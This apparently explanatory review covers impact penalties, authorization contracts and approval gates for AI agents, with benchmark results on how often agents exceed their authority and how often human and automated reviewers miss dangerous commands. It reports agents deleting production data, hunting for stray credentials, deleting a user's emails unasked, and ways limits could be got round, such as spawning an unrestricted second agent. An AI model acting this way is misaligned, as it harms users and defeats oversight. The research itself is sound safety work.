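They tested this in text adventure games where the player can lie, steal or hurt people to get ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored the options on one concern, such as honesty or harm. One game gave these averages over 10 runs of 100 steps:

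| Setting | Ethical violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The penalty roughly halved the violations, and reward fell only slightly at the two looser targets. But the games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the action Sonnet judged to have the fewest violations. This measure therefore depends on a judge that can already identify harms, whereas the original measures were meant to work without a list of them.

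Overman and Bayati prove that average harm over a long run approaches or falls below the target if the baseline action is harmless and the software receives feedback on the harm after each step. They acknowledge that real feedback is often sparse or unreliable and that a long-run rate is a poor control for very rare catastrophes. For example, PocketOS lost its database in one call, and a low average over the agent's other calls would not have helped.

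### Low impact for a very powerful AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider a more extreme case, an AI that could take over the world while pursuing a harmless goal such as making paperclips. Their baseline is a world in which nobody turned the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing.

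Everything an AI does moves atoms, so they needed a way to ignore unimportant differences. One proposal describes the world by billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|,

where w is a possible world, V_w is its list of measurements, P is a probability, X is the event that the AI starts and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. (This R is a penalty, not the reachability function.) Because R compares predictions, an unforeseeable effect hardly counts. If an AI makes a voter's breakfast and the choice of food happens to swing a close election, its impact is still low. Their other proposals measure how much the AI's existence would matter to a wide range of goals, or how hard it would be to detect later that the AI had ever run.

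None of these proposals included an experiment. They also target harm on a larger scale than the loss of one company's database, which would hardly affect the air pressure in Dhaka or the Shanghai exchange.

### Objections and replies

An impact measure depends on how the designer describes the world. Suppose the designer records which of ten places vase 1 is in, but only whether vase 2 is intact. Vase 1 then has 11 possible values, including "broken", and vase 2 has 2, so there are 22 states. If the agent can move vase 1 freely, breaking it puts 20 of those states out of reach, for a relative reachability penalty of 0.91. The penalty for breaking vase 2 is only 0.5, even if the vases are identical.

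In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) give the example of an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, noticeably shift the orbits of the planets. Measured by displaced mass, killing all humans would be trivial in comparison. They conclude that a measure of change has to include what people care about. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also describes a general side-effect metric as difficult to define.

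Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps using human feedback. Turner and colleagues could reply that five random goals were enough to protect the crate, but those goals still assigned rewards to states the designer had defined. Naiff and Goel argue that people agree about impact more than about values, since supporters and opponents of an invasion would both call it a major change. A cautious designer could use the highest impact rating anyone gives. Asking people to rate impact rather than value makes the problem easier, but the measure still depends on human judgement.

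Another difficulty is that some useful tasks require large changes. An operator could start with a penalty so heavy that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next one might skip the safe range. A safe range might not exist, because the news that an AI had done anything could affect economic policy. They propose exempting the wanted result from the penalty, but if that result is a message, the message itself could be dangerous.

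They also describe two AIs that aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each calculates one coordinate and considers only worlds where the other is switched off. The laser would miss in those worlds, so each AI can give its coordinate and still count as low-impact. If people then use both coordinates, the laser hits the asteroid. This method fails if either AI can see that the other is running.

Small impacts can also add up. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an essay on attainable utility preservation, counts each of a single agent's actions separately toward a fixed limit, measured in units of the impact of a minor act such as making one paperclip. Splitting a large action into small ones doesn't lower the total, and later actions can't reduce it. But a separate limit for each agent doesn't restrict the combined impact of a thousand agents that each delete one record. Armstrong and Levinstein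 suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but they call this a patch for one problem and say it doesn't prove there are no others.

Doing nothing can cause harm, as when a self-driving car on a winding road stops steering and crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that a stepwise inaction baseline would not penalise this car for spilling coffee, because the coffee would also spill if the car did nothing and crashed. "Keep following the road" would be a better default, but they know of no easy way to define such defaults for every task.

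Refusing to reduce the penalty when an agent undoes a change also has a drawback. Naiff and Goel mention a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and ought to close it again. Closing the door is offsetting, and so is the cleanup that Weld and Etzioni's *restore* condition requires. A stepwise penalty gives no credit for offsetting and, if the measure also counts reversible changes, penalises it. Naiff and Goel suggest allowing offsetting for a short time, before other people have started to rely on the change.

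Attainable utility also measures only the agent's own abilities, so an agent might get around a limit on gaining power by creating a second agent that the limit does not cover. The agent also calculates its impact from its own picture of the world, which may be wrong. The PocketOS agent believed that its deletion would affect only staging, so it would probably have calculated a small impact. Naiff and Goel found little research on errors of this kind.

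### Approved changes count as impact

Even with a perfect model, an inaction baseline would misjudge the agent that had orders to delete 40 log files. Suppose the agent has restored the 2 configuration files, so the only permanent changes are the 40 deletions and the email to customers. The logs would still exist if the agent had done nothing, so the deletions count as deviations just as the email does.

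Suppose the agent earns 100 points for the task and incurs a 2-point penalty for each permanent change. Deleting the 40 logs as ordered incurs a penalty of 80 and leaves 20 points. The email adds only 2 to the penalty, so the agent will accept it if that saves more than 2 points' worth of time. Raising the penalty per change doesn't solve the problem, because above 2.5 points the agent does better by ignoring the order. It can also lower its total penalty by deleting only 30 of the logs, although the principal wanted all of them deleted.

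Relative reachability does even worse with the email. Each log deletion halves the number of reachable states, so after 40 deletions the email adds 2⁻⁴¹, less than a trillionth, to the undiscounted penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein observed that designers usually know the change they want much better than all the changes they fear. If the penalty exempted the 40 named files, it would no longer count the deletions but would still count the email. The baseline would then be the result the principal approved, which somebody would have to describe precisely enough for software to check.

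## Comparing actual effects with what a human authorised

Researchers have proposed several ways to write down an approved result so that software can check it. The simplest is a list of what the agent may change.

### Lists of permitted changes

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives the example of a robot that a person tells to turn off a switch, with doors, boxes and a carpet in the way. The paper describes the robot's surroundings as a set of features, such as whether a door is open or the carpet is clean. The robot knows that it may change some features and must not change others, but has not been told about the rest. Zhang, Durfee and Singh argue that a trustworthy agent changes only what the user has explicitly permitted, so the robot leaves an unmentioned feature alone unless it asks and gets permission.

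Weld and Etzioni's *dont-disturb* allows any change that nobody has prohibited, so it misses the customer email in the log-file example. A list of permitted changes catches the email because nobody permitted it.

A strict default can force the agent into a slow plan, so it needs a way to choose which question to ask. Suppose a robot knows a permitted route that takes 10 minutes. Crossing the carpet would save 8 minutes and moving a box would save 5, but it can ask about only one of them. Its regret is the time it loses compared with a robot that knew both answers. If it asks about the box and the answer is no, it could lose 8 minutes, because the carpet may have been allowed. If it asks about the carpet, it can lose at most 5. Under the minimax-regret rule, the robot asks the question with the smallest worst-case loss, which here is the one about the carpet.

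This method assumes that the robot starts with at least one safe plan. A later paper from the same group, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drops that assumption. Its robot tries to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

A list of permitted changes doesn't cover what the agent has to achieve. An agent that did nothing would comply with it perfectly.

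### Approved tasks and the subgoals that agents add

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, put the limits and the goal into one structured contract, which the principal has to approve. The contract records:

- states that the task must never reach
- conditions that must hold when the task ends
- the sequences of effects that the agent may produce
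- limits on resources, such as which accounts the agent may touch
- obligations that the agent still has to meet, such as getting a review.

Ordinary text gives the agent no authority under this scheme. Software may translate a request into a contract, but the principal or a trusted policy service has to approve the translation.

The contract covers sequences of commands because a harmless command can become harmful after another one. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent is diagnosing a failed software release. It may select an unreviewed version, record a review and send customer traffic to the selected version, but it must not send customers to a version that nobody has reviewed. The final command is the same whether or not the review took place, so a fixed list of allowed commands has to accept both sequences or reject both.

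Agents on long tasks also set their own subgoals, and a new subgoal can change what counts as finished without anyone noticing. In the same example, the agent replaces its goal with "production responds" and drops the review. Zhu and Wang's checker treats every new or revised subgoal as a request for authorisation. It allows a subgoal only if its possible effects stay within those of the goal above it and completing it still contributes to that goal. If the checker can't decide, or if the policy or the relevant facts have changed, the agent has to wait.

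The checker was tested on 96 cases in matched pairs, where only one version of each task drifted beyond the contract. It prevented every forbidden state in the 48 drifted cases and let all 48 harmless ones finish. Another checker that tracked only the sequence of effects missed 11 violations involving things such as resource limits and outdated information.

These results hold inside a small world that the researchers described completely. Their proof also assumes that every effect passes through the checker and that each effect is described correctly. If a contract had listed PocketOS's production volume as part of staging, the checker would have allowed the volume to be deleted.

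### Approving a consequence as well as a command

A principal can approve a command without knowing what it will cost. The Authorization Closure Graph, the system in which a traveller has to approve the loss of $152 separately from the booking, has three rules for deciding whether an existing approval covers a consequence. A developer chooses one for each kind of consequence:

- **Inherit:** the consequence adds nothing new, so the existing approval covers it.
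- **Bounded:** the approval covers the consequence if it stays within a limit the user set. An $80 fare is acceptable under a $100 cap, but a $120 fare is not.
- **Confirm:** the user has to approve the consequence itself, as with the $152.

Each approval applies to one version of the facts. If one passenger's fare rises from $80 to $120, the system marks the payment that used the old fare as out of date and asks the user to revise that passenger's cap. It keeps the approvals for the other passengers. Just before the call runs, it checks again that nothing has changed.

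Wang and colleagues tested their system without its separate approval of consequences. Across 50 simulated airline tasks with three models, the number of runs with an unsafe change rose from 6 to 18 out of 150. They also built ClosureBench, a test that changes permissions or facts just before a recorded action. The full system allowed no unsafe actions in this test, while the version that approved only actions allowed them in 351 cases. The airline result is more informative, because they designed the ClosureBench cases to target the checks that the weaker version lacks.

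Both tests used simulated users. Developers also have to specify each tool's consequences in advance, and the system can't ask a user to confirm any they leave out.

### Calculating the divergence

An authorisation therefore needs a set of permitted effects and a smaller set of required ones. In the log-file example, the principal requires the deletion of 40 log files. They might also permit a restart of the logging service, in case the agent needs it. The agent would then fail if it left any of the 40 files undeleted, but not if it skipped the restart.

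The following formula is an illustration rather than an established measure. Within the effect boundary, let A be the set of actual effects, P the permitted effects and Q the required ones. Then

D = |A \ P| + |Q \ A|,

where \ means "without" and the bars count the members of a set. The first term counts unauthorised effects and the second counts missing ones. Dividing D by the number of effects that are actual, required or both gives a share.

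| Run | Actual effects | Unauthorised | Missing | D | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes 40 logs and 2 configuration files, triggers 1 email | 43 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7% |
| Deletes 40 logs and restarts the logging service | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Deletes only 30 logs | 30 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 25% |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 100% |

Most principals would consider the run that emailed customers worse than the one that left 10 logs in place, but it looks better by count, so the effects need weights. Suppose a company gives each log deletion a severity of 1, each configuration file 5 and the email 100. The unauthorised effects then add up to 110, and the email accounts for 91% of that. As a share of the whole run, the divergence rises from 7% to 73%. The run that left 10 logs has a weighted divergence of 10.

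Limiting the total of unauthorised effects is safer than limiting their share. If the principal had ordered 4,000 deletions instead of 40, the same three unauthorised effects would make up less than 0.1% of the run by count, even though customers would have received the same email. The count also depends on how the software divides up effects. If it recorded the deletion of a whole folder of logs as one effect, 3 of the 4 effects would be unauthorised. Severity weights reduce this problem if the folder's weight equals the combined weight of its files, but the weights still depend on someone's judgement.

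The comparison also depends on whether to count effects that the agent later reverses, for example by restoring the configuration files. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, count a refused effect as a violation even if the agent undoes it. Their approach is better for judging whether the agent stayed within its authority, while the final state is more useful for finding what still needs repair.

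Deng and colleagues also measure unauthorised and missing effects separately, because a test of only one kind of error would give a perfect score to an agent that either always acts or never acts. They tested both kinds of agent on 100 cases, running each case once with an approval and once with a refusal. The agent that always acted completed all the approved work but also caused all 100 refused effects. The agent that never acted caused none of the refused effects but completed none of the approved work.

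### Predicting the result before the call

Software can compare effects with the authorisation at two points, before the call and after it. The full sequence is:

1. Predict the state that the call would produce.
2. Compare that state with the authorisation, and allow or block the call.
3. If the call runs, read the resulting state.
4. Report whether each expected condition is true, false or unknown.

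Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe the first half formally. A transition function Δ takes the current state s and the proposed call t and gives the predicted state s′ = Δ(s, t). A policy determines whether s′ is acceptable. If it isn't, the gate blocks the call, discards the prediction and reports the problem to the agent.

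The gate often has to decide with uncertain information. In one example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an agent wants to send text to an outside service, and the text depends on two earlier messages. A classifier gives a 0.45 probability that the first message contains confidential information about a certain company, and 0.25 for the second. A gate that tests each message against a threshold of 0.5 would allow the call. But the call violates the authorisation if either message is confidential. The probability that at least one is confidential is 0.59 if the two are independent, and could be as high as 0.70 if they are never both confidential. Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate an upper limit that holds however the probabilities are related, so their gate would block the call.

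That limit is only as reliable as the classifier's estimates, and the method assumes that an attacker cannot make the classifier fail more often. The gate also needs an accurate transition function, Δ. If Δ omits the rule that triggers an email to customers when a configuration file disappears, the predicted state will not include that email.

### Requested and realised effects

A gate has to decide on the basis of what a call asks for, which may differ from what it does. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, write Req(a) for the effects that a monitor understands action a to request, and Eff(S, a) for the effects that it produces in state S. Their safety guarantee is a chain:

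Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B.

Here ⊆ means "is contained in", P is what the agent is currently allowed to do, and B is a ceiling that only the user can change. If every containment holds for every action, no effect can exceed the ceiling.

A gate can check the second link by comparing the request with the permissions. The first is harder to check, because a tool may do more than its call suggests, especially after its provider changes it. At PocketOS, the request named one volume, but the volume's backups were lost too. Zhang and Zhang offer a proof but no experiment, so they do not show how often the first link fails in practice.

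They also point out that an approval can become outdated even when the agent has not changed. Permission to edit and test code may no longer be suitable once the task moves on to releasing it, because releasing code has more serious consequences. Their grants therefore list the changes that leave an approval valid. Any other change suspends the approval, even if the next effect would still be below the ceiling.

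### Reading the state back

After a call, the tool's reply is weak evidence of what happened. A request can time out after the server has carried it out, or return a success message when only part of the work is complete. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) adds a verifier that reads the state of the external system. It returns "true" if the intended effects are there, "false" if they are not, and "unknown" if it can't tell yet, for instance because one copy of a database has not received the update. The software repeats the action only on "false", and on "unknown" it waits and checks again.

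They tested this with a small Gemini model in a simulator that injected such faults. One task was to record an invoice, and the other was to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. The table gives the share of runs that duplicated an effect, with 25 runs per setting.

| Fault rate | Customer: retry without checking | Customer: check first | Invoice: retry without checking | Invoice: check first |
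|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

At the high fault rate, the agent that retried without checking completed 96% of its invoice tasks, but 76% of its runs contained a duplicate. A verifier that looks only for the required effects would therefore have passed most of the runs with unauthorised duplicates. The paper's example check for the customer task has the same gap, because it tests the customer's status and activation date but not whether the agent sent exactly one message.

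Mansoor and colleagues wrote the verifiers by hand for two simple workflows, so the results do not show how well the method works with real services. A verifier for unauthorised effects is also harder to write than one for authorised effects. Software can confirm that a log file is gone by looking for that file, but to confirm that nothing else changed, it has to inspect everything inside the effect boundary. It then needs an inaction baseline or a record of who made each change to separate the agent's effects from other people's.

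Some effects also appear only after the check. Suppose the mail server in the log-file example sends its queued messages every 10 minutes.

| Condition | 1 minute after the run | 15 minutes after the run |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 log files are gone | True | True |
| The configuration files are still there | False | False |
| Customers received no email from this run | Unknown | False |

A verifier that reported "true" for the email after one minute would be wrong about the run as a whole, even though the result was correct at that point. It can avoid this mistake by returning "unknown" until the queue is empty, but only if someone has given it information about the queue. Some effects never become visible to the software.

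### AuthorizationBench

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study how often agents exceed their authority. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not asked for, then expanded them into AuthorizationBench, a benchmark of 286 tasks. Each task has a contract that lists the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it and the actions outside the authorisation. In one case, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the right answer, but it exceeds its authority by also posting sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

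The test environment doesn't block the unauthorised actions, and the agent can always complete the task without them. Each task contains a source of pressure, such as a vague instruction, a tempting shortcut or a planted command. The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs.

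Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and it was almost the same for completed tasks as for all runs. The overall rate was also about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high reasoning effort (19.1%). In matched tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%).

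Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go beyond what the user authorised in one of them. That conclusion is too strong, because the tasks come from known failures and every one includes a pressure to overstep. The rate for everyday work could be much lower. On the other hand, the judge checks only for the actions listed in each contract, so it misses any unlisted overstep. The runs also lasted about five minutes at most, which left little time for an agent to drift.

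A language model judged the runs. A human who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its decisions about authority.

### Approvals and refusals that have no effect

Deng and colleagues ran simulated retail tasks to the point where the agent needed a human's decision, then continued each one both with an explicit approval and with an explicit refusal. Across 100 cases for each of three models, the agents caused none of the 300 refused effects and completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. In some of the other seven, the agent asked again about something the human had already approved. One of these questions was reasonable, because the price had changed.

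Deng and colleagues' results differ sharply from AuthorizationBench's, although the two studies used different models and tasks. The most likely explanation is that Deng and colleagues' agents received a clear refusal, while those in AuthorizationBench had to infer the limit from the instruction. Current models seem much better at obeying a specific refusal than at recognising what they were never asked to do. Even so, with no violations in 100 refusals per model, each model's true violation rate could be as high as 3.7%.

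Most of the failures that Deng and colleagues found were in the software around the model:

- CrewAI, a framework for building agents, lost 336 of 672 approved effects when a run resumed after a pause. It had recorded the approvals but did not put the waiting steps back on its schedule. A repair restored all 672.
- Google's Agent Development Kit lost one of two approved cancellations in all three test tasks, with every model, when the human approved both in a single combined reply. Separate replies worked.
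- In another framework, Agno, a human approved a bank transfer on condition that a minimum balance remained. A different payment then reduced the balance, and the transfer went ahead anyway in all four test cases.
- Of 59 public workflows built with n8n, an automation tool, 4 carried out the protected action after the human had clicked "Reject". Three of them never tested the answer, and the fourth wrote "Approved" in the branch for refusals.

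A gate that inspects only the human's answer would miss all of these. The researchers found them by comparing the answer with what happened to the underlying records. They chose cases likely to reveal problems and repeated many of those cases, so the numbers show that specific faults exist but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

### Harm and authority as separate tests

Many safety tests for agents score only whether an action causes harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues object that such tests miss failures of delegation. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. It removes only promotions, so it would pass a test for harm.

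To measure how much such a test would miss, they wrote 91 pairs of tasks in which the unauthorised action did direct harm in only one of the two. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the action did direct harm and 20.8% of runs where it did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the whole benchmark, 36.6% of the oversteps came from tasks without direct harm.

The benchmark did not measure how users react, so it can't settle whether a deleted promotion matters, and a principal might reasonably say that it doesn't. The matched pairs still provide a practical reason to count harmless oversteps. If agents overstep about as often when the stakes are high, an agent that deletes promotions without permission may well delete important messages too. Severity weights help in judging the damage from one run, but an unweighted count is more useful for deciding how far to trust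 the agent next time.

Checking only commands misses a different set of failures. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that people approve individual operations while the consequences build up across the task. A record might contain 47 approvals and no indication of their combined effect. The essay relies on incidents rather than measurements, but the experiment on consequence approval supports its argument, since unsafe changes tripled when users approved only the action. Zhu and Wang's release example shows the same problem with just two commands.

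A check on authorised effects can miss a consequence that nobody predicted if it uses a list of forbidden effects, as AuthorizationBench does. A list of permitted effects is safer because anything unexpected counts as divergence. However, it also produces false alarms, since every harmless temporary file or log entry counts as divergence until somebody permits it.

### Vague instructions

All of these comparisons need an authorisation clear enough to compare with. "Clean up the staging server" could mean deleting 40 old logs or removing everything not in use. If the software interprets the instruction broadly, almost nothing the agent does can diverge, but almost everything does under a strict interpretation. Huang calls an instruction with no specified outcome a licence rather than a task.

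Reviewers can disagree about what even a fairly specific instruction authorises. In one AuthorizationBench task, the user asks an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The AI agent also sends the venue, city and ticket tier. The human reviewer judged the extra details unauthorised, but the model that judged the run treated them as part of the context.

The agent can ask what the user meant. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This does not prove that asking prevents overstepping, because more cautious agents may both ask more and overstep less. Agents also often asked too late. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked something, the first question came after the first overstep. The simulated user always knew what they wanted and refused every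 unauthorised proposal, which real users will not always do.

A clear instruction also has to remain available after a human gives it. Huang reports that a researcher at Meta told an agent to suggest emails to delete but to take no action until she said so. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting her messages. A limit stored outside the agent, where the gate can read it, would still be available if the agent lost the instruction.

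### Approvers who do not understand the consequence

A person can give clear, specific approval without understanding the consequences. Suppose the principal who ordered the 40 log deletions believed that the server kept copies. If the approval covers the command itself, only 3 of the 43 effects diverge from it. If it covers only the consequences the principal understood, all 43 diverge, because the principal never authorised the permanent loss of the 40 files. Software cannot observe what the principal understood, but it can record what it showed them before they approved.

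Wang and colleagues' system therefore shows the user the exact action and its important consequences, and ties the approval to that display. For the log files, a useful message would say that the deletion is permanent and that no copy exists, while the command alone would add little. At PocketOS, where the two volumes shared a name, a user might well have approved a confirmation request that gave only that name.

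Even a better display can show only the effects that were predicted. In the log-file example, the principal would not learn about the email to customers, even by reading the whole confirmation message, unless somebody had already recorded the rule that sends it.

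## Deciding when to pause or halt an agent

Once a gate has predicted an action's effects, it needs a rule for how to respond. The five possible responses range from letting the action run to stopping the agent altogether.

| Response | When it fits | Example on the staging server |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The principal authorised the effect | Deleting the 40 log files, if the principal knows that no copies exist |
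| Proceed and notify | The effect fits the task, and somebody can restore the earlier state | Changing a logging setting after saving the old one |
| Ask | The effect may be unauthorised and would be costly to undo | Deleting a 41st log file that has no copy |
| Refuse | The principal forbade the effect, or the likely loss is greater than the action is worth | Sending an email to customers |
| Halt | The agent's next actions are also suspect | The agent has deleted configuration files and is searching for another credential |

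Halting an agent stops its whole run, whereas an agent that is refused one action can still look for another way. Whether the agent should ask beforehand or notify people afterwards depends mostly on reversibility, since a notice about a permanent deletion arrives too late to help. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, recommends that actions people review only afterwards be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

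### When a question is worth its cost

Asking takes a person's time and delays the work. Let p be the probability that an action is a mistake, meaning that its effects would diverge from what the principal authorised. Let d be the probability that the reviewer catches a mistake, L the residual loss if a mistake goes through, and c the cost of asking. If the agent proceeds without asking, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the expected cost is c + p(1 − d)L, because some mistakes still get past the reviewer. Asking is therefore cheaper when

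p × d × L > c.

Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are mistakes, the reviewer catches every mistake, and each question costs $5. If a mistake would lose $10,000, asking saves an average of 0.02 × $10,000 = $200, so the agent should ask. If a snapshot reduces the loss to $100, asking saves an average of only $2, so the agent should proceed without asking. Asking breaks even when a mistake would lose $250.

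In the test, p depends on divergence and L on reversibility, whereas POLAR's threshold of 0.80 depends only on reversibility. The test still leaves out several important factors.

The test leaves out the option of refusing. If the expected loss that remains after a review, p(1 − d)L, exceeds the value of the action, the gate should refuse, however cheap the question is. The test also leaves out the chance that a reviewer rejects a correct action. A 1% chance of wrongly rejecting work worth $1,000 adds about $10 to the cost of asking, twice the cost of the question itself.

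Expected loss is a poor guide to rare disasters. A one-in-ten-million chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $1, so under the test the agent would proceed. A company that could not survive the loss might reasonably object, and nobody can reliably estimate such a small probability. The estimates of p and L also have to come from outside the agent. The PocketOS agent thought it was deleting a staging volume, so its own estimates of both would have been too low.

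Under this test, the agent would never ask about an unauthorised effect that causes no loss, such as deleting promotional emails, because L is 0. A principal who cares about such effects needs a separate check that the agent is authorised to act. The test also applies to one action at a time and assumes a fixed d, but people become less attentive as questions accumulate.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

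The most detailed published figures on this come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless. A perfect reviewer would approve 98% of actions if 2% were mistakes.

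An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also tested the automated reviewer in its new auto mode on the same commands, and the reviewer blocked 937, or 89%.

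These catch rates change the break-even loss considerably. The table keeps the 2% error rate and the $5 cost, although an automated check costs much less.

| Reviewer | Mistakes caught | Ask if the loss would exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | $250 |
| Auto mode in the experiment | 89% | $281 |
| Human tester, early in a session | 17% | $1,471 |
| Human tester, after 50 requests | 5% | $5,000 |

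In the last row, asking this reviewer is a waste of money, but that doesn't make a $4,000 mistake acceptable. The operator should instead reduce the loss, refuse the action or find a better reviewer. Unnecessary questions also make the important ones less useful. When the catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, the value of asking about a $10,000 mistake falls from $34 to $10.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that its automated reviewer was better. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose database is at risk. Real users may be more careful, but Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

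People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual requests. They probably reject some plans because they prefer a different approach, not because they noticed a danger. Still, a plan lets the user consider the combined consequences of its steps, with only one request to answer.

### Which actions need a human

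Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that a gate could require approval far less often if it applied only to irreversible actions. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

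Claude made these classifications one call at a time and could not see what a customer's systems did afterwards, so it would have missed, for example, an automatic email triggered by a deleted file. It also could not always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. It sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is closer to an upper limit.

The same research found that people supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action, since what matters is whether a person is in a position to intervene.

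This argument is good for reversible actions but much weaker for permanent ones, because a person watching has to notice the mistake before it takes effect, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. An operator can combine the two approaches by monitoring the reversible actions, which are the majority, and requiring approval only for the small share that nobody can undo.

### An automated reviewer that considers both measures

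No published system appears to calculate reversibility and divergence separately and combine them in one formula. Claude Code's auto mode comes closest, but it relies on a language model's judgement. It has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans since August 2026.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project it is working on without a check. For most other actions, a classifier checks for signs of danger, including irreversible loss, and then checks whether the user authorised that particular action. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tries to delete branches from a remote server. The classifier blocks the deletion because it is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches. Its rules also cover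 searching for stray credentials, which is how the PocketOS agent got its token.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. A quick filter checks each action first, and the classifier reasons at length only about flagged actions. Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 ordinary calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority.

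| | Ordinary calls blocked | Unauthorised dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The longer reasoning removed most false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. The sample had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but got the authorisation wrong. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. It found evidence that the user had agreed to something but did not check whether that agreement covered the full consequences.

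Later versions of the classifier may do better. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, attacked it with synthetic examples, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

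Human review of what the classifier allows adds little unless the reviewer is attentive or the stakes are high. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the humans caught only 6, about 5%. With a 2% error rate and a possible loss of $10,000, a second check by such a reviewer is worth about $1, less than the $5 it costs to ask. If the possible loss is $1 million, the check is worth about $114. This fits Anthropic's advice that people should still review high-stakes production changes themselves.

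When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer way. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns control to the human, or ends the run if nobody is available. This is a simple circuit breaker, a rule that stops activity automatically when a warning sign reaches a set level. Repeated blocks may mean that the agent is trying to do something the user would not want, but a long harmless run can also reach the 20-block limit. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would get 20 mistaken blocks in about 5,000 checked calls. The breaker also doesn't stop a single destructive command that the classifier allows.

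### Losses that add up across agents

Even a perfect check on each action can allow too much in total. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, gives the example of a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company will accept $250,000 of exposure in a day. When a supplier's prices jump, all the agents have a good reason to buy at once. Every order is within its limit, but together they commit the company to far more than anyone approved.

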